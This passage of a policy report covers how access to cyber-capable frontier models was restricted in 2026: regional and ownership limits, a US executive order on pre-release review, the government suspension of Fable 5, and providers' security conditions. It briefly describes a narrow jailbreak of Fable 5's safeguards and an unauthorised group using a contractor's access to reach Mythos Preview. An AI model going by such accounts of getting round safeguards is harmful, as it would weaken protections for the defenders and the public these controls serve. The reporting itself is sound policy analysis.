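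IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (the IAPP is an association of privacy professionals) describes OpenAI's offer to help defend European institutions and utilities, which OpenAI used to look more generous than Anthropic. The week before, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier warned that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and would secure access to Mythos "if needed". Those powers let the office evaluate a model as a regulator, but they wouldn't give a bank's security team access to it.

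On June 2 Anthropic announced that the roughly 150 new Glasswing members were based in more than 15 countries, and that it intended to expand "much further" geographically. Anthropic didn't name the members, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* noted, so outsiders couldn't check how many were in each country. Some members announced themselves. *Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and KISA join Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Ko, 2026) reports that three large South Korean companies and the country's internet security agency had joined. In Tokyo, Hitachi (2026) said it would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in software for energy and other infrastructure.

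Japanese organisations also turned to Anthropic's competitors. Hitachi planned to get OpenAI's cyber models through Trusted Access for Cyber, as part of what Hitachi (2026) calls OpenAI's Japan Cyber Action Plan. By August, Japanese banks were working with both Anthropic and Google on cyberdefence, according to *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026). An excluded organisation can bargain better when it has more than one provider to choose from.

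The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had more difficulty getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join Glasswing, but the two sides still had to agree on what Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* calls "secure access" on the European side. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview while ENISA was cut off.

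ENISA may never have had working access that it could lose. *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026) reports that on July 1 the Commission confirmed the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". Approved US organisations had begun to get Mythos 5 back a few days earlier (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Techzine reports that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations after the government lifted its order on June 30. It describes the access Europe later gained as only partial, because ENISA doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1. An announced invitation is therefore poor evidence that an organisation can use a model.

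### Who owns the customer

In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test to its terms, which already barred use from certain countries, including China. Companies from those countries had been getting around the earlier rule through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that serve this purpose, and suggests the new rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

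Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The policy was new because it focused on who owns a company rather than where it is located, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

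Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 80% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Shenzhen company 48% of the Singapore firm, just under the 50% threshold. But each company holds a majority of the next, so the Shenzhen company can choose who runs the holding company and, through it, who runs the software firm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether to multiply the shares or follow the chain of majority owners. Its broader wording about control would probably cover this firm either way, but a customer with a complicated ownership chain should ask Anthropic before building on Claude.

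Anthropic gave three main reasons. Governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary's staff may be unable to refuse, whatever their own views. The companies could build products that end up serving a hostile military. They could also improve their own models through distillation, which here means training them on Claude's outputs.

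The ownership test suits these concerns fairly well, because legal pressure on a parent company reaches its subsidiaries abroad. But it is also crude, since it excludes a Chinese-owned game studio that wants help with its website and misses an independent front company that buys access for someone else. Anthropic also wrote that responsible AI companies should serve "US and allied strategic interests", which is a political aim as well as a security measure, though customers can dispute it because it is public.

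### Which reasons hold up?

Companies have stated three of the reasons in the table below themselves. Outside observers inferred the other three.

| Reason | Where it comes from | Limit it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing capacity | Inferred by Leicht | Cloud region |
| Theft of weights | Inferred by Leicht | Cloud region |
| Privacy law | Inferred by reporters, about Google | Country |
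| Competition law | Stated by Apple, about Siri | Country |
| Distillation | Stated by Anthropic | Ownership |
| Foreign legal pressure | Stated by Anthropic | Ownership |

Leicht argues that capacity matters because AI differs from ordinary software. Selling another copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served someone else. Developers short of chips may therefore see little benefit in entering another market with its own compliance costs. This is a good argument for limiting the total number of users but a weaker explanation for excluding particular countries, since answering a prompt from Berlin takes as much computing as answering one from Boston. Google's December expansion is also hard to reconcile with a general shortage, because a company without enough chips for Europe would be unlikely to open 184 other markets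 on the same day.

The risk of weight theft is a plausible reason to keep a model in a few well-guarded data centres. But it doesn't justify refusing access to a user in Paris, who would send prompts to a data centre in Virginia and never receive the weights.

A copier can distil a model through an ordinary API account, without breaking into anything. It sends the model a very large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It makes no difference which data centre the answers come from. Leicht cites reports that distillation has helped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind the best models, and expects stricter identity checks as a result. He also notes that many employees at the leading companies think they could handle the problem through usage policies and monitoring. If they are right, a provider could check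 accounts for signs of distillation and rely less on their owners' nationality. Distillation is a weak reason to exclude a European central bank from a model limited to 200 vetted organisations.

AI law is the least supported explanation for the delays described here. Companies may well be cautious about the EU's AI Act, but neither OpenAI nor Google blamed it for these delays.

### Do regional limits leave allies exposed?

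The simplest complaint about regional limits is that they don't restrict where attackers strike. A criminal who gets a similar model can attack a bank in Frankfurt as easily as one in New York, but the New York bank may be the only one that has had months to prepare. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates a bottleneck that could affect Europe's control over its own technology.

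A limit based on nationality is especially hard to defend on security grounds. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that the June order did not address American cybercriminals, but denied access to French or British defenders protecting critical infrastructure. The European Commission said such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

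The longer-term worry is allies' dependence on American models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June cut-off showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wished. It predicts that countries will respond by building their own models or adopting open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw once a user has a copy. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. American limits meant to hold China back could therefore push allies towards Chinese models.

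Countries without access still benefit when widely used software is fixed, because the fixes cross borders. Banks outside the program also had some protection. S&P Global reports that Sergio Ermotti, chief executive of the Swiss bank UBS, told investors in April that UBS was in close contact with technology partners testing the model and could take all the steps needed to protect its assets, though he had an obvious reason to sound calm.

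RUSI's own article accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, including vetting experts and controlling the environment in which they work. It also warns that attention to frontier models may distract organisations from basic measures such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. A bank that lacks these measures would probably gain more from them than from Mythos. The IAPP article criticises the nationality test, but it rejects the idea that the episode was a "kill switch" for Europe and treats it as a security problem that needs better governance.

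These replies justify a short delay while a provider checks that a foreign organisation can keep the model secure, but they don't justify choosing by country when the provider could apply the same security requirements everywhere, as Anthropic said it did for the members it added in June. The dependence argument is even stronger, because it doesn't rely on Anthropic having chosen badly. After the company had decided to widen Europe's access, a government that Europeans didn't elect ordered another change to it.

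Leicht proposes that allies bargain for access instead of asking for it. A country could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contract guaranteeing access to the best models, and cut off the power if they broke it. This would give the companies a strong reason to comply, but the contract wouldn't bind the US government. Leicht hopes that companies with money invested abroad would lobby against any restriction. In June, however, Anthropic had to withdraw its models first and negotiate afterwards, and the restrictions lasted until June 30. Even if lobbying succeeded, an allied hospital or bank could be without the model during the weeks when it was most needed.

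## Releasing under government review

Until the spring of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who would get a new model first. By the end of June, without any new law from Congress, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to customers whose names officials had seen.

### How the White House became involved

The government first intervened over Claude Mythos Preview. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from late April that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies. The White House and Anthropic had only just begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software. Critics later cited that dispute as a reason to doubt the government's motives.

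In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

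PBS reports that President Trump called off a May signing event for an executive order because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version on June 2, with a shorter review period than some in the industry had expected. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) calls the new approach a striking reversal, because on his first day back in office Trump had rescinded a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests.

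### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with new models in one short section. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
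- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

The order covers a model if its hacking abilities reach a threshold. Agencies had 60 days to set the threshold and build the tests, and both are secret. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides whether each model qualifies. Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

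The order's 30-day period ends on the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. Public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before then.

Suppose a company gives the government a finished model on March 1 and the government uses all 30 days. Trusted partners get the model on March 31. If the public has to wait another 13 days, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, general release comes on April 13, about six weeks after the model was ready.

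The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because the disclaimer covers only that section and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Another clause rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue officials who took 45 days instead of 30. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose restrictions that the voluntary framework could not.

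### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
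| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

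The government acted after learning of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Digital Today, citing The Information, reports that the government justified the action by saying Anthropic had refused to fix vulnerabilities in the two models. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, wrote on social media that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected requests to either fix the problem or halt the model. If that is accurate, the government issued the directive as a last resort after Anthropic had ignored a warning.

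Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. It said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It considered the bypass narrow and said it revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. Before the launch, the company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases by the leading companies.

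The two accounts conflict over whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act before the directive, and there is little public evidence to settle the question. Anthropic has the better evidence in the technical dispute. By June 30 it had tested eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce the most worrying result in the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' opinion, but misreporting it would have been risky while the same department controlled the company's exports.

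A limit based on nationality was also a poor fit for the problem, which a new classifier eventually solved for everyone. The government seems to have used export controls because they were available, though the law behind them is designed to restrict foreigners rather than to address faulty safeguards.

Mythos 5 returned first, to selected American organisations. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". By then Sacks was warning that limits on access to America's best models endangered Trump's own AI strategy.

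To get its models back into use, Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said its engineers would work alongside the government's testers, and it promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing capacity for government research.

The company also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use, and how easily others could find them. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. The scale needs outside scrutiny because the companies writing it will also be assessed by it, but it would have given both sides clearer criteria to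 argue about in June.

### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

The government intervened with OpenAI while Anthropic's models were still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to its source, officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

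Officials had not been consistent about such abilities. Earlier that week OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for approved defenders. The new version scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly above the figure Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview, yet Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found much less political pushback. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users, whereas anyone could use Fable 5, but this does not fully explain the difference, because the June directive had also taken Mythos 5 away from vetted users.

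The preview began on June 26 with three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first customers as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan say the government had approved these customers. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback, which could mean anything from a courtesy to a veto. Outsiders don't know whether officials ever objected to a name.

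OpenAI complied but objected in public. It did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest path to a broad release.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons for a phased release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. This kept it below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI said it was releasing Sol in phases partly because such tests can't capture every way people might use a model. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the same day that the company had been planning an open launch, so customers could not tell how much of the restriction OpenAI would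 have chosen for itself.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), 13 days after the preview began.

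The official was right about the law, since nothing in the order obliged OpenAI to wait, but critics think this is irrelevant. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly concludes that a program described as voluntary works as mandatory advance approval.

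OpenAI might have agreed to a limited preview anyway, since it had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' source. But it had also just seen a competitor lose its newest models overnight, which gave it a strong reason not to risk refusing.

### The framework nobody published

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August, but the White House then declined to release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

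Public information about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed at the White House on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

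That last request makes the tests more useful, because an early version may behave differently from the product and lack its safeguards. It also makes the delay more expensive, because the company has to hold back a model it could otherwise sell.

Open-weight models are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios reports that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

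Exempting open models is backwards on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a check before release matters most for open models. The exemption makes more sense as a bet that open models are not yet as dangerous as closed ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues report that open models did not yet match the best American ones, but Axios had reported in June that two security evaluations found Chinese systems had already caught up on cybersecurity. If open models reach the secret threshold, a framework that covers only closed models will delay defenders' access to American models while attackers download open ones with similar capabilities.

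The US government also can't make a Chinese developer submit a model for review, so reviewing only American open models might send their users to Chinese ones.

The NSA helped lead the testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies, because they have read the rules and smaller competitors haven't. A start-up can't plan for a review if it doesn't know whether the review applies to it.

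The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers. Companies have since released several powerful models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber in November, and outsiders can't work out for themselves whether these were covered because the threshold is secret. In December, officials were still involved in access decisions, helping to review applicants for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier, according to the company's guidance.

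### Who counts as a trusted partner

A trusted partner gets a head start on repairing its systems and a commercial advantage over competitors who have to wait. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

The trusted partner list is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for joining it. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's invitations were least likely to reach these organisations. If officials used the list to include them, government involvement would correct a weakness in the companies' own choices. The public cannot tell whether officials have done so, because neither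 the criteria nor the list of members has been published.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that roughly 100 organisations had approved access in early August. She calls the list "industrial policy without accountability" and doubts that researchers, small firms or civil society groups will ever have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already writes technical standards for industry, consult the security agencies and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then make its case by describing the grid it runs, without needing contacts in Washington. Anthropic already publishes requirements of this kind for security testers.

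### US review before UK testing

The order also left allied governments unsure of their role. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and in October Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

In September, the US government asked for its review to come before UK testing. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, so the request affected an established arrangement. A government worried about hacking abilities understandably wants to see them first. But if American officials use their full 30 days, the company must either postpone its launch or give British testers less time.

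The public would also learn less from shorter British tests. The institute published its results on Mythos Preview, including the model's failures. De Mooy notes that, days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. The two governments could avoid most of the problem by testing at the same time, which would also let each check the other's findings.

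### What a provider now has to do

Taking part is voluntary, but a company with a model that is good at hacking would be unwise to plan a launch without it. The order, the reported framework and the two June cases suggest the following steps:

1. **Ask early whether the model is covered.** With a secret threshold, a company can't work this out alone. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the classified tests and consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans.
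2. **Prepare a near-final version with its safeguards.** Officials want to test something close to the product. In June they were as concerned with Fable 5's safeguards as with its abilities.
3. **Agree on how the government will protect the model.** The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The developer should settle them before it hands anything over.
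4. **Assign technical staff to the review.** OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6.
5. **Propose trusted partners.** The company should keep a written reason for each name, since the government hasn't published any criteria.
6. **Plan for a sudden restriction.** Another law firm, in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

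Nationality checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June, but they would also mean collecting citizenship documents from a vast number of people who mostly want help with emails and code. A simpler precaution is for business customers to keep a second model ready. Anthropic's older models worked throughout the suspension, so a company that had tested its software on one of them could have switched the same evening.

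### The case for review

The best reason for the government to get involved is that the companies' restraint, as with Mythos Preview, is voluntary. Most people a cyberattack would hurt, such as patients in a hospital that loses its records, are not the AI company's customers and have no influence over what it releases. Officials are supposed to represent them, and may also know things about foreign hackers that the company does not.

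Early access gives the government time to prepare as well as to test. The order set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. If the clearinghouse works, a covered model could help repair public systems before its general release. The Congressional Research Service thinks a review window could also reveal sooner how a model can be abused.

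Many critics of the process accept that the government can have a legitimate role in releases. De Mooy calls review before release "reasonable in principle". The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations considered the order a good start that needed more robust policy.

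Others oppose the delay itself. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that constant competition between the labs had driven AI's rapid progress. If American companies must pause before every release and Chinese ones don't, the gap between them could shrink. A single thirteen-day delay is unlikely to decide who leads, but six weeks for every model would be more serious, given that Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months.

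Review might also catch few risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that the review period could be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about AI models would attract attackers.

The evidence so far is limited. In Anthropic's case, government pressure produced the new classifier, but the technique it blocks had given attackers little advantage. In OpenAI's case, the public can't judge whether CAISI's extra testing led to any improvement.

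### What critics demand

Most of the critics' demands concern how officials use their power. De Mooy lists five questions that should have answers in a legitimate process, and the Federation of American Scientists also calls for independent assessors. The government may have met some of these demands in the unpublished framework, but those protections are of limited use to the affected companies and customers, who can't read them.

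| Demand | Position on the public record | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | The threshold is classified, and officials share it "as appropriate" | No |
| Time limits | Government access lasts up to 30 days, but the trusted partner phase has no limit | Partly |
| Criteria for early access | None published | No |
| Written reasons | None required by the order, and Anthropic's letter in June gave no specifics | No |
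| Appeal | None in the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court | No |
| Public reporting | None required by the order | No |
| Independent assessment | The NSA's director decides which models are covered, with no outside check | No |

The government has a fair argument for keeping some of the tests secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that labs could try to game the benchmarks used in regulation, which would be easier if they had seen the questions. De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keeping the tests classified, much as older export controls combined public thresholds with secret methods.

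A public threshold could be based on the amount of computing used to train a model. A draft bill in Congress uses 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers know this amount before training begins. But it is a poor measure of danger, because more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a little extra training afterwards can make a model much better at hacking. De Mooy would therefore use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

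When the time limit expires, De Mooy wants the model released by default, unless officials name a legal power to restrict it and explain why. She would also allow reviewers only five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Under this system, OpenAI would have known in June which outcome applied to GPT-5.6 and what it had to do to move to the next.

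An appeals process needs written reasons, because a company can't challenge a decision that nobody has explained. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants access to the courts, and possibly a power for Congress to overrule restrictions. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that grants the Republican National Committee early access before an election but refuses the Democrats. Under the present arrangement, the public might never learn of such a decision.

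The Federation proposes independent assessment by research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. An outside assessor would add time and cost, but could catch technical errors, such as mistaking an ability that many models share for a new danger, as Anthropic believes the government did in June.

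Even if the government met every demand in the table, the order would still cover only individual models, while businesses increasingly use groups of agents that pass work to one another and share tools and data. De Mooy points out that a single model's test score can't show how failures spread through such a group or which permissions one agent passes to the next. She wants officials to at least commit to reviewing whole systems.

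Congress could settle much of this. Several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft bill with the computing threshold, would add transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider whether to keep review voluntary or require it. A law could both require review and limit officials' discretion. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the day it had to switch off its models.

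## Monitoring approved users and withdrawing access

A provider approves an applicant based on what it knows at the time. Later, an employee may leave with a working login, a thief may copy a password, or an approved company may secretly sell its access. Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent this by attaching security conditions to approval. They also monitor how customers use the models and can reduce or withdraw access.

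### Security conditions after approval

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has stricter conditions in its higher tiers. The table shows the conditions as of early December 2026, based on Anthropic's guidance.

| Control | Failure it guards against | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access only for chosen workspaces or roles | Access spreading to staff who don't need it | Yes, except on Team and individual plans | Yes | Yes |
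| Seat limit | Sharing and resale | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stolen passwords | From December 15, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on API keys | Stolen keys | Keys must expire within seven days; no keys from December 15 | Keys turned off | Keys turned off |
| Company-controlled devices | Infected or lost personal computers | No | Yes | Yes, with malware protection |
| Outbound network controls | Data or attacks leaving the company's network | No | Yes | Yes |
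| Background checks | Dishonest insiders | No | Yes | Yes |

On most products, approval takes effect only after an administrator turns it on. In Claude Console, the administrator assigns the program to a workspace, a separate area with its own members and credentials. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the program then applies only to traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements. The organisation's default workspace doesn't qualify for the cyber program.

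Suppose a bank has 400 programmers and nine malware analysts. If approval covered the bank's whole account, a thief who got into any programmer's login would also get the relaxed safeguards. If approval covered only a separate workspace for the analysts, the thief would need an analyst's or administrator's login. A company on a Team plan can't divide its staff this way, because approval applies to every user.

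Seat limits are stricter than they look because every administrator of the organisation counts as a seat. A testing firm with 70 testers and six other administrators would need 76 seats for Red Team Access, which has a limit of 75. All of its workspaces would lose access until it removed someone. This is a harsh penalty for adding one administrator, but it makes wide sharing difficult. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application.

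A seat limit can't stop a reseller who passes hundreds of customers' requests through one login. Anthropic has to catch that by monitoring.

Phishing-resistant login prevents an attack that can defeat ordinary two-step login. An attacker can use a fake login page to collect a password and a one-time code, then enter both on the real site before the code expires. A physical security key responds only to the genuine site, so the attacker gets nothing usable from the fake page.

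API keys carry a different risk, because anyone who copies one can use it. A key is a string of characters that a program sends to prove which customer it belongs to, and programmers sometimes publish keys by accident in their code. If a key expires after seven days, a thief who copies it two days after its creation can use it for at most five more days, but that is still long enough to attack someone.

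From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's login system and receives a temporary credential. A thief would have to keep stealing new credentials or break into the system that issues them. The change will probably be hardest on small teams whose scripts still rely on keys.

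Anthropic can enforce some of these conditions better than others. Claude Console checks a workspace's settings and leaves the workspace inactive until it meets the requirements. The organisation attests to its own background checks and device controls, and Anthropic's guidance doesn't describe any later inspection.

### OpenAI's account rules

When an individual Daybreak member registers the required physical security key, OpenAI checks signed information about the key's model. Members who joined under the earlier rules had until October 1, 2026 to comply.

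Account recovery is deliberately slow. A member who can no longer sign in must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. OpenAI says its support staff can't bypass the process, so a thief can't get into an account by deceiving them. But a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

For companies that use the API, an owner of the organisation's account turns on Daybreak for a particular project, and the company's program must also select Daybreak in its requests. GPT-6 Cyber also requires the customer's internet address to be on an approved list. This check would stop a thief from using a copied key at home, but not from inside the company's network.

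### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-known failure so far came from Anthropic's own suppliers. A small group in a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed where the model was hosted, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

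On April 22, Anthropic told PYMNTS that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). The public learned of the access from journalists, and Anthropic's wording suggests that the company may have too, though it could already have known. Outsiders apparently used one of the world's most tightly restricted models for about two weeks.

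Anthropic was already running classifiers on partners' requests at the time, but these were designed to detect dangerous tasks. They would have found little to flag if an unauthorized group asked the model only for harmless things. Developers therefore also have to monitor for signs that someone other than the approved user is using an account.

Anthropic's April statements don't describe a fix. By October it required stricter logins and controlled devices from customers who wanted Red Team Access, but it has not linked those rules to the incident. The rules also apply to customers, not Anthropic's contractors. Careful vetting of the Glasswing partners could not have prevented the incident. A provider of a restricted release should apply its conditions to its own staff and suppliers first, since they may have access before any customer does.

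Some recent attempts at misuse also involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September. Anthropic gives no number but says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

### Why monitoring conflicts with zero data retention

Many banks, hospitals and law firms use AI models under zero data retention, which means the provider normally keeps no copy of their prompts and outputs. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse.

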